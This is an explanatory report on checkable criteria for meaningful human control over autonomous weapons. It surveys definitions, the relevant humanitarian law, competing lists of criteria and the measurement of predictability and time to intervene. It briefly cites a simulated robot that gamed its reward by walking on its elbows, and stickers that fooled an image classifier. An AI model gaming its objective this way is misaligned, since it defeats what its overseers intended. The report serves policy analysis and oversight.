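# Checkable criteria for meaningful human control over weapons

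## Why human control over weapons needed criteria

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use some, often to shoot down incoming missiles. Many states, researchers and campaigners hold that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, a phrase coined by the British non-profit Article 36. The phrase doesn't specify what would count as meaningful control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that the states and experts who had made proposals all accepted the need for some human control over force but disagreed on how and when people should exercise it. Researchers have therefore tried to break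 the phrase into separate conditions that someone could check against an actual weapon.

States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts, set up by the treaty's 2016 review conference, drafts texts for the states. Ziegler (2026) reported in November, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that the talks continue without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

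### Selecting and attacking

Lawyers call selecting a target and attacking it the "critical functions". According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, the US Department of Defense and the ICRC define autonomous weapons in different words, but both definitions are based on these two functions. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a drone that navigates by itself falls outside the definition if a person picks what it hits, as does software that only recommends targets to a commander.

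The ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things in its surroundings, such as heat, sound, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, which is the sensor data it treats as a sign of a target. If they match, the weapon strikes. This doesn't require artificial intelligence. A landmine works the same way, using a pressure plate as its sensor, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

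The person who activates an autonomous weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as the core problem. Unlike someone aiming a rifle, who judges one target at one moment, this person has to judge every event that could match the target profile while the weapon is running. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape, which the sensor cannot distinguish from the soldiers' trucks.

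How many existing weapons this definition covers is disputed. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, thought that autonomous weapons, whatever they turned out to be, mostly did not exist yet, and that a definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. The ICRC's definition covers mines, some loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area until they find a target) and the rapid-fire guns that defend ships. This broader definition is more useful for testing criteria because it includes weapons with a service record.

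For two years the Geneva experts argued over whether "identify" belonged beside "select" and "engage" in their description of these weapons. They dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argues in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, that no choice of verbs will help much, since selection is a process with many stages. People decide which kinds of object may count as targets, build the profile and set the confidence required for a match, and the machine does the rest. On this account, autonomy is a division of labour between people and machine, and the practical task is to find out which parts each performs.

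### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for that division is a loop, meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Scharre and Horowitz define three positions for the human:

- **In the loop:** a person has chosen the specific target or group of targets, and automation only helps the weapon reach it. A pilot who fires a homing missile at an enemy aircraft is in the loop.
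- **On the loop:** the system selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air defence system has a mode of this kind. At least 30 countries had or were developing such defences in 2015.
- **Out of the loop:** the system selects and engages targets, and nobody can monitor it or step in. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars.

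These labels record where a person sits in the sequence. They say very little about how good that person's control is.

A pilot fighting beyond visual range does not see the enemy aircraft, even as a picture on a screen. A computer indicates a possible target, typically from radar, and the pilot weighs its altitude and airspeed, its friend-or-foe signals and the general situation before firing. Scharre and Horowitz call this a human decision, and that seems right. But a second pilot who fires whenever a symbol turns red, without weighing anything, is just as much in the loop. Article 36's background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) starts from two premises. One is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense. The other is that most people find it unacceptable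 for a machine to apply force under no human control at all, and the paper left open everything between these two cases.

The middle label, "on the loop", has a similar weakness. Armed forces put people on the loop because attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that, for the same reason, a supervisor may be unable to stop a wrong engagement before it happens and may only be able to prevent the next one. Such a supervisor still counts as someone who "can intervene", even though the intervention comes too late for anyone hit by the first shot.

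The label "out of the loop" covers very different systems. Scharre and Horowitz remark that it applies to both a mine and a toaster. Among weapons, it applies to both the landmine and the Harpy. A simple mine responds to whoever treads on it, whereas the Harpy carries a library of hostile radar signatures chosen by people and breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. Classifying the Harpy as out of the loop doesn't settle whether these restrictions amount to enough control.

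DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, suggests that the shorthand has lasted anyway because we find it comforting to have a place in or on the loop. DiNapoli thinks the idea worked for simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems have grown complex. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that meaningful human control concerned the processes and rules by which people govern the weapon, and never required a person to pull the trigger for every shot. If so, an assessor also has to examine what the user knew and what limits the user had set before the weapon fired.

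### The law behind the criteria

Most proposed criteria serve international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict. Three of its rules do most of the work.

Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

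All three depend on facts that change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. It may be a lawful target while it carries them, but afterwards it is a civilian vehicle again. A tank is much easier to classify because it is military by nature, however it is being used at the time. This is why so many proposals would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

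The law ties these judgments to the "attack". Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. One attack may include several applications of force against several objects. Article 36 argues that because the Protocol addresses its rules to people, a person must make a legal judgment about each attack, and a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new judgment. The organisation worries that autonomy will broaden what counts as one attack. If a week of machine operations across a whole province counts as a single attack, one judgment on the first morning covers all of it, and a commander could approve the operation on its broad expected results although some strikes within it would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 says that the law needs some boundary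 on an attack in space and time in order to function, and that nobody has drawn one.

The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object as an attack that begins when the weapon is activated. Human judgment has to come before the machine takes over, so users must satisfy themselves at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is running. Nobody could do this for an unrestricted weapon, but someone might for a weapon that can strike only warships, in a small stretch of sea, for an hour. The familiar limits on target, area and duration follow from this reasoning, because they reduce the number of possible outcomes until a person can think them all through.

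Sari thinks the ICRC is wrong to focus on the moment of activation. In his analysis, the duty to verify a target has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. The last part cannot be done at activation because there is no specific object to confirm yet. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the sensor has found a launcher rather than a civilian van. The machine must therefore do some of the verifying. If the law required people to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC itself does not accept that conclusion.

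Sari seems to be right about the sequence of events. The ICRC's limits still serve a purpose, though, because the machine's final check matters much less where only warships can come within range. The disagreement also matters less for criteria than one might expect. Sari would let people hand a verification task to a machine only where the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and can account for the result afterwards, and someone has to check that condition too.

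States already have an occasion for such checking. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. A reviewer has to be able to predict what the weapon will do, and in the ICRC's view must repeat the review if a modification, or the weapon's own machine learning, changes how it selects or engages targets. *Evaluating human control* (2017), published by Article 36, an organisation named after the provision, therefore presented its proposed conditions as guidance for weapon reviews, to accompany a new legal duty to ensure meaningful human control. Reviews alone would probably not be enough, because states disagree about which limits the law already contains, so honest reviewers in different countries can apply different tests to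 the same weapon.

### Criterion, indicator, threshold

A checkable condition has three parts, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as one. A criterion is a condition that a weapon, or a use of it, must meet to count as under human control. An indicator is observable evidence that the criterion is met. A threshold is the value of the indicator at which the criterion changes from unmet to met.

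Suppose a ship's gun fires on incoming missiles by itself, and the criterion for human control is time to intervene. A natural indicator is the number of seconds between warning and impact. If the ship's radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, the indicator is 30 seconds. The same gun would pass with an accepted minimum of 25 seconds and fail with a minimum of 60. The missile's distance and speed determine the 30 seconds, but the minimum has to be based on something else, which could be experiments on how quickly operators can assess an alarm, a legal view of what an operator must have time to consider, or a bargain between governments.

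Diplomatic texts tend to state criteria without saying how to check whether they are met. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva experts' working draft, calls on states to ensure that these weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate their effects. Both demands are sensible, but the draft gives no number for either and no way of finding one. Article 36 acknowledged the same gap in its own proposals. It wrote that each element of control would need a test of sufficiency, and it did not claim to supply the answers. It also thought that changing the adjective would not help, because "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" control are equally vague until someone says what they require.

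Some lawyers doubt that filling the gap is wise. The ICRC holds that distinction requires judgments of context and value that are hard to reduce entirely to a formula, such as whether a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. This is a good argument against coding the law into a weapon, but a weaker one against criteria for control, which need only measure whether a person was in a position to make the judgment. Sari also objects that a shallow definition could mislead states and would be worse than none. Any threshold that negotiators pick for convenience carries that risk. But if the matter is left open, each state assesses its own control, and two governments can both report appropriate control over the same gun while one gives its operators a minute and the other gives them five seconds.

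The ship's gun illustrates two questions that recur throughout this report. The first is whether assessors can score the criteria consistently. One reviewer might start the clock when the radar first detects the missile and get 30 seconds, while another starts it when the alarm sounds on the operator's console 8 seconds later and gets 22. If the minimum is 25 seconds, the first reviewer passes the weapon and the other fails it. The second question is whether passing shows real control. Even if the reviewers agreed on when to start the clock and measured exactly the same time, the operator might still have nothing on the screen to distinguish a missile from an airliner.

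## Article 36's key elements and the lists that followed

Article 36 drew up its first list of criteria in *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a paper about British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less firm. The ministry wrote in 2011 that, once an unmanned aircraft could search for targets and report them, letting it fire on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". It thought this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law. Article 36 replied that the ministers' promise needed to be more specific. If setting some parameters of the mission were enough to count as human control, every weapon would qualify, because somebody does this even for a fully autonomous weapon.

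The organisation named three requirements for control over an individual attack:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and later.
- **Action:** a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

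Article 36 did not present the list as complete. It also said that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects.

The action requirement is weaker than it looks, because switching on a ship's gun in the morning could count as the positive act for every engagement that day. The list also has no requirement for the machine itself, so an operator could satisfy it by having good information, pressing the switch and accepting responsibility, even if the weapon behaves erratically.

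Two memoranda for diplomats began to fill this gap by looking at weapons already in service. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the example of sensor-fused artillery shells. The gunner fires the shell into a chosen area, where its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first object that matches, which might be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. The commander cannot choose between these objects, so control has to come from the target profile, the size of the area and the length of the search. Article 36 (2014) added that neither manufacturers nor states had published which civilian objects fit the profiles of such weapons, or what testing they had done to find out. Outsiders therefore could not check the information requirement even for an existing weapon.

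### Four elements in 2016

By April 2016 the list had four elements. Article 36 built them on its two premises, which rule out both force without any human control and a person who merely presses a button on a computer's cue. The elements describe what more is needed:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon responds in expected ways. It seldom fails, and when it does fail it avoids the outcomes people most want to prevent. Practical users can understand how it works.
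- **Accurate information** on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. This includes the harm a commander wants to avoid, the objects that will match the target profile, and the kind of force. A heavy explosive that scatters fragments widely needs a different assessment from a projectile that strikes one narrow point.
- **Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.** A person activates the weapon while the information is still fresh. If the weapon may run for a long time, some means of stopping it may be necessary.
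- **Accountability to a certain standard.** This covers the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

Article 36 listed predictability under the technology but considered it more fundamentally a product of the weapon and its surroundings together. A large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. In equally complex surroundings, though, a larger area or a longer running time always means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's intentions may change. Ten minutes over one square kilometre therefore allows more control than an hour over ten square kilometres. This reasoning does not show whether an hour over one square kilometre allows more control than ten minutes over six, or whether any of these uses allows enough.

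The elements apply to individual attacks because Article 36 reads the law as requiring people to make judgments about each one. Since each attack needs a specific military objective, Article 36 inferred that a machine may not set itself a new objective without human authorisation. It also gave the practical reason that planners can estimate the danger to civilians more accurately when they assess a few expected events in a small area over a short time. An explicit duty of human control would keep the meaning of "attack" limited to this local scale, whereas national reviews alone might adopt whatever broader meaning suited the new weapons.

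### Questions for a weapon reviewer

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned the four elements into questions for weapon reviews. The reviewer first considers whether the components that identify, select and apply force to targets are predictable, reliable and transparent enough. The evidence includes performance against the design specification, test results, and the instruction and training of operators. The reviewer also has to find out how the system sorts objects into targets and non-targets.

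Most of the questions come under information. The reviewer works out which military objects fit the target profile and which other objects, including people, also fit it. The reviewer then examines how developers tested the match and what might disrupt it in different settings. For the sensor-fused shell, this would mean finding out whether tractors and school buses fit the profile. The reviewer also asks whether the commander can limit the weapon's area and duration tightly enough to evaluate the particular strikes it may make, and whether circumstances could change while the weapon is running so that a strike becomes useless, undesirable or illegal. The reviewer then considers whether profile, place and time together would let a commander make an informed decision to launch. The reviewer checks the munition's physical effects too, since a large blast matters more when nobody knows exactly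 where it will occur.

On intervention, Article 36 wanted reviewers to establish how long the system could run, how many times it could apply force, and whether a commander could deactivate it or change its operating parameters after activation. It also wanted them to establish what the system could report back, and whether those reports would let a commander judge if it should continue. On accountability, it asked about command responsibility for the attack and, separately, who is responsible for the technical performance of the system and its parts.

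This was a real improvement on the earlier lists. Two reviewers with the same documents and access to the weapon could check whether it has a working off-switch, how long it can run and which vehicles match its target profile. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether its reports are good enough for an informed judgment, and choosing how to measure that is a separate problem. A reviewer also cannot settle each question in isolation because, as Article 36 pointed out, a system with broad target profiles might need tighter limits on area and time than one with narrow profiles.

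### Sufficiency without thresholds

Nearly all the 2017 questions depend on the word "sufficient" or a similar term. The technology must be sufficiently predictable, the area sufficiently constrained, and the commander sufficiently informed. Article 36 acknowledged that the framework does not show where control becomes insufficient. It thought future technologies would be too diverse for one detailed definition, and that some environments would allow closer control than others. It therefore preferred a broad principle with practical guidance.

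The 2016 paper gives the example of a weapon that will strike each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. Article 36 thought it might be reasonable to treat this as one attack if the commander knows the area and the vehicles are fairly close together. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what surrounds them, until at some distance a legal assessment of the whole group becomes unreasonable. Neither existing law nor the list of elements specifies that distance.

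The organisation kept this approach in its treaty proposals. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposed that users must "sufficiently" understand the system, "sufficiently" evaluate the context, and "sufficiently" limit duration and area. States would agree on these rules first and judge particular technologies against them later. For example, a system might use a profile of an enemy tank that was created through machine learning. An evaluator would have to know how the learned function works and how its outputs affect the system's behaviour before deciding whether a user could understand the system well enough.

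These are good reasons not to set one numerical limit for all weapons, since an hour over open sea is very different from an hour over a town, but they are weaker reasons not to offer a method for finding one for a given weapon and setting. Article 36 itself warned in 2013 that, without tight parameters, armed forces would let weapons operate on their own over ever wider areas and for longer periods as this became feasible or convenient. A standard with no thresholds does little to prevent this, because each new weapon can be slightly less constrained than the last and still pass.

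In 2024 Article 36 stated that existing missile defences, such as Iron Dome and Aegis, can operate under meaningful human control because their users can understand what triggers them and can control where and for how long they run. This is a reasonable argument about information and context, but it doesn't address whether an operator could stop a wrong shot in time.

### A list drawn from weapons in use

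Scharre and Horowitz, who had defined the three positions in the loop in February 2015, published a rival list a month later. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared what advocates had demanded with how armed forces already fight, from soldiers entering a building to pilots firing beyond visual range. They concluded that control has three components:

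- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre thought states would not adopt any definition that excluded weapons they already used without controversy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on these weapons, had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people had fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They preferred the "adequate" information of Article 36's 2013 list, meaning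 enough for each person to judge whether their own part was lawful. A pilot striking a planned target may rely on the lawyers and staff who approved it, and each of them remains responsible for their own decisions.

The rock example is a good reply to anyone who wants an abort button on every weapon, but a poor guide to weapons that search for hours. A rock lands almost at once, close to where the thrower was looking, whereas a searching weapon can meet people who were not in the area at launch. Article 36's wording handles both cases better because it makes the need for intervention grow with the weapon's running time. The two researchers' think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), later moved partly in this direction. CNAS (2016) told states that people must keep the ability to decide when engagements should end, though this did not require watching every weapon in real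 time.

The method is also somewhat circular. If the components come from weapons already in use, those weapons will nearly always pass. Horowitz and Scharre counted automatic air and missile defences among the systems under meaningful control, with people accountable for their use. Yet their real-world example of a possible "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is responsible, involved one of these systems. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots.

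They left two larger questions open. One was whether control must apply to each attack, as Article 36 insisted, or could apply at a higher level, for instance when a commander sets the rules of engagement. The other was whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or just a way of complying with existing ones. CNAS (2015) told states that it took no position on whether they should adopt the concept.

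### Control before, during and after an attack

Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, wrote a companion to the April 2016 paper with the political scientist Heather Roff. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the control of technology in general and arrives at the same four elements. They set a stricter standard for transparency, under which a user should be able to question the system about its goals, its subgoals and the reasoning behind its actions.

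Roff and Moyes's account of intervention is looser. They allowed that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that a person, a process or another system could intervene. This makes the element achievable for very fast weapons. But a circuit that halts a gun within picoseconds is a safety device that carries out a decision an engineer made long before the attack, so counting it as human intervention stretches the term considerably.

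The main addition divides control into three layers. Before a war, people build control into design, acquisition and training. During it, commanders exercise control over attacks, and Roff and Moyes held that this must happen at the tactical level, so an order from a strategic headquarters cannot replace it. Afterwards, institutions hold people to account. For this layer, Roff and Moyes suggested treating weapons strictly as tools, so that existing rules on command responsibility would apply. They also mentioned Roff's comparison of autonomous weapons with the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and so could the operator of an autonomous weapon who neglects similar duties.

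### Kwik's synthesis

By 2022 there were dozens of such lists. Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, thought they disagreed less than they seemed to and that the confusion came from treating each criterion as a separate demand. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he collected any statement published between 2013 and 2021 by states, organisations and scholars that said some condition was necessary for human control or contributed to it. He sorted these conditions into six categories from a 2020 study by Amanda Musco Eklund, then merged and divided the categories until they fitted the material. He also searched for phrases such as "is a function of" and "can be achieved by", which indicate that one condition affects another.

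The result has five elements. They follow the order in which a "deployer", meaning whoever decides to use the weapon, would reach them:

1. **Awareness** of the system, of its setting, and of how the two will interact, including what the enemy may do to disrupt the weapon.
2. **Weaponeering**, a military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect on a target. Here it includes rejecting the autonomous weapon altogether.
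3. **Context control**, which means restricting targets, tasks, area or time, keeping civilians out of the area, or keeping a live link through which an operator can step in.
4. **Predictability** of the outcome.
5. **Accountability** for it.

The elements are causally linked. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and awareness and limits together allow prediction. The deployer's knowledge and foresight then supply the mental element of responsibility, and the decision to deploy supplies the causal element. On this account, a commander can still be blamed when the machine picked the target, because the commander knew what the machine might do and deployed it anyway.

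The table sets the lists side by side.

| Condition | Article 36, 2016 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Kwik, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities of the weapon | Predictable, reliable, transparent | Design and testing that ensure effective control | Predictable, reliable, transparent; users can question its reasoning | Enter through the deployer's awareness; predictability is a goal |
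| Knowledge | Outcome sought, technology, context | Enough on target, weapon and context to act lawfully | Outcome sought, technology, context | System, setting and their interaction |
| Decision to use force | Timely human judgment and action | Informed, conscious decision | Human action while information is still relevant | Weaponeering, including the option to reject the weapon |
| Limits on area and time | Part of knowing the context | No separate component | Part of knowing the context | Part of context control |
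| Intervention after launch | Potential for it; may be necessary in long operations | No general duty to abort | By a person, a process or another system | Part of context control, but disputed |
| Accountability | Separate element, including the wider system | Result of the three components | Separate element, including organisations | Result of the other elements |

Kwik took from Eklund the view that predictability is a goal of control rather than a part of it, and he extended this view to accountability. Predictability comes from understanding the weapon and restricting its use, so a commander cannot add it to an attack separately. A peer reviewer of Kwik's article singled this out as an important proposition. An assessor who gives credit for a small area and a well-informed operator, and then more credit for the resulting predictability, counts the same thing twice.

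The argument works less well for accountability. Kwik wrote that accountability follows naturally once the earlier elements are in place. Those elements make it fair to blame somebody, but they don't ensure that anyone investigates a strike or that a court hears the case. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes were right to treat the institutions that do this as a separate requirement.

The synthesis also leaves open how far a commander who poorly understands a system can compensate by restricting it much more tightly. Kwik accepted that such compensation is possible, but he also cited his earlier argument that if a system is too opaque to understand, this alone rules out any lawful use. Both could be true if no restriction helps below some minimum level of understanding, but he left the required amount of transparency to later work. The same reviewer thought he might be underestimating the "black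 box" problem in artificial intelligence, which is that even experts often cannot explain why a system produced a particular output.

Kwik found that his sources openly disagreed, and not only in wording, about whether people must take part in decisions in real time. Some held that they must, while others denied that the law requires any live link to the weapon. He kept the link in his framework and marked it as disputed.

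Kwik's exercise is limited as evidence of agreement. He gave every statement equal weight regardless of source, and six of the texts he drew on came from Article 36, Moyes or Roff, so some of the convergence is within a single group of people. Even complete agreement would show only what the participants believe control consists of.

### The argument over "meaningful"

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly after 2013. In 2014 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took it up and asked whether the control should be over the weapon, its critical functions or individual attacks. Human Rights Watch (2016) used it to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that virtually all states at the Geneva talks wanted to keep human control over force, though they qualified it differently. Article 36 had collected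 some of the variants. France and Germany wrote of "sufficient" control and South Africa of "necessary" control, while Canada would accept either meaningful control or appropriate human judgment. The Netherlands accepted "meaningful" but thought the standard already followed from existing law and practice, so no new rule was needed. Britain later settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

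The United States delegation's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) shared other delegations' complaint that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. The delegation preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" because the relationship between people and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the moment of engagement. Horowitz and Scharre worried instead that an undefined phrase would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seemed to resolve the issue while everyone meant something different by it.

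Article 36 replied that critics who focused on the adjective had missed its purpose, which was to mark a point that states still had to negotiate. It suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase simply because no state had invented it. It would have accepted another adjective, but it chose "meaningful" because the word implies something of human significance beyond an administrative check. In its view, "appropriate" suggests that the standard changes with the context, while "effective" and "sufficient" concern only outcomes.

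This is a fair answer about the adjective, but the American alternative also replaces "control" with "judgment". A commander can judge a situation carefully and still have no way of making the weapon act on that judgment. In 2017, Article 36 described control as the mechanism that carries human judgment into the working of the machine. An assessor testing for judgment could stop at what the commander knew and decided, while one testing for control would also have to check whether the decision could affect what the weapon did.

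The dispute has continued in the Geneva drafts, where several states have pressed for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States declined to accept fixed thresholds and repeated its preference for appropriate levels of judgment. Campaigners have become less attached to the original phrase. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) said the substance mattered more than the specific term. The organisation was more concerned that the drafters had deleted a requirement for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", most of which closely resembles Article 36's element on technology. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a paragraph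 on helping users understand how their systems work. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep two other measures, which would ensure that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters and that someone can deactivate it. It also asked the drafters to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

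## Predictability, operator understanding and time to intervene

Almost every list of criteria asks that a weapon be predictable, that its operator understand it, and that someone have time to intervene. Few lists define these terms closely enough to test. In 2020 UNIDIR published Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of predictability and understanding in military AI. In *Mystery Machines*, its press notice for the study, UNIDIR complained that nobody had made clear how to measure or enforce the right level of either. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, restated the study's main finding that neither quality is fixed or measurable in the same way everywhere. Both depend on who is using the system and where. A manufacturer therefore cannot give a weapon one predictability score that holds for every user and place, but an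 assessor could still score a given weapon with a given crew in a given place.

### Predicting the machine and predicting its effects

According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, people use the word "transparency" to cover explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which followed a meeting with independent robotics experts, distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (knowing how it will perform in a particular circumstance). It also separates "narrow" predictability, which is knowing the process by which the system works, from "broad" predictability, which is knowing what will result from using it. The table adds transparency and suggests how to measure each quality.

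| Quality | What it describes | Candidate indicator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often the system fails to work as intended | Failures in tests and service | Failures per 100 activations |
| Transparency | How far a person can inspect its workings | Share of past engagements that a user can trace from sensor reading to shot | Percent |
| Predictability of the machine | Whether a person can say what it will do with a given input | Share of test inputs for which a trained user forecasts the right action | Percent |
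| Predictability of effects | Whether a person can say what will follow from using it here and now | Share of trials that end within the user's forecast, and the number of outcomes the forecast allows | Percent, and a count |

An anti-personnel landmine would score well on the first three rows because its mechanism is simple and dependable. It would score badly on the fourth, and the ICRC blames this for the mine's record of harm to civilians.

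Software can also combine known rules with unknown effects. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, describes the American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems as running on fixed if-then rules, so their behaviour could in principle be specified completely. Yet Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them a British Tornado whose friend-or-foe transponder had failed. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, attributed the loss partly to Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were so wide that a friendly aircraft without a working transponder could match them. An engineer who knew the rules could have worked out that Patriot would classify such an aircraft as a missile, but the crew did not know that one was coming.

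Machine learning makes the machine itself harder to predict, because neither the developer nor the user knows exactly what the system has learned. In an example from the ICRC, developers rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground, and it flipped over and walked on its elbows. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions. If a system keeps learning after deployment, earlier predictions about it may no longer apply.

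The table gives two indicators for effects because a forecast can be correct but useless. For example, a user who predicts that a radar-targeting loitering munition will hit a radar of the programmed type somewhere in 500 square kilometres, or nothing, will nearly always be right. The ICRC still calls such a weapon highly unpredictable in its consequences, since the user does not know which radar it will attack or whether civilians are nearby. No autonomous weapon would meet this standard if it were applied strictly, because all of them are triggered by their surroundings. A more workable test is whether the outcomes grouped in the forecast differ legally. It hardly matters which radar the weapon finds if every radar of that type is in empty desert, but if one is on the roof of a hospital, the forecast is too broad and the user needs a smaller area or a narrower target profile.

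Testing provides only limited support for a forecast. The ICRC notes that nobody can test every input, or even know what share of the possible outputs the tests have covered. Low failure rates also take many tests to establish. A weapon that fails once in a hundred activations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure, so 300 tests without a failure can only support the claim that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

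Even then the result holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. UNIDIR (2021), describing its study *Known Unknowns*, said that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated. In a war, an enemy will also constantly look for such failures and try to cause them. Researchers have made the image recognition used in self-driving cars misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few small stickers on it.

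### Does a larger area always mean less control?

Article 36 claims that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer running time always reduces control. One argument for this is that anything that can happen in one square kilometre in ten minutes can also happen in the ten square kilometres around it over an hour, along with much else. If everything else stays the same, the chance of at least one unforeseen event therefore cannot fall as the area or the time grows.

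A small model shows how fast that chance can rise. The figures here are illustrative and describe no real battlefield. Suppose civilians enter an area at random and independently of one another, at a rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per hour. The probability that none enters is then

P(none) = e^(−0.01 × area × time)

with the area in square kilometres and the time in hours. For 10 square kilometres over half an hour the expected number of entries is 0.05, and the chance that nobody enters is about 95%. For 100 square kilometres over two and a half hours the expected number is 2.5, and the chance drops to about 8%.

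Only the product of area and time matters in this model. It can therefore compare cases that Article 36's reasoning leaves open. An hour over one square kilometre and ten minutes over six both give about a 99% chance that no civilian enters. If states required a 95% chance, the model would limit use to roughly five square kilometre-hours. A commander could then run the weapon over 10 square kilometres for half an hour, but over 100 for only three minutes.

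The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions change the answer substantially:

- **People already there.** The formula counts only arrivals. If civilians are also present at the start, at an average of 0.01 per square kilometre, there is a 63% chance that at least one is inside the 100 square kilometres when the weapon starts, and a short running time does nothing about that.
- **Groups.** Families and convoys travel together. If the same number of people arrive in groups of five, the 8% becomes 61%, but each arrival puts five people at risk.
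- **The way in.** Entries rise with area if people come out of houses scattered across it. If they walk in from outside they have to cross the boundary, and a square with ten times the area has a boundary only about three times as long.
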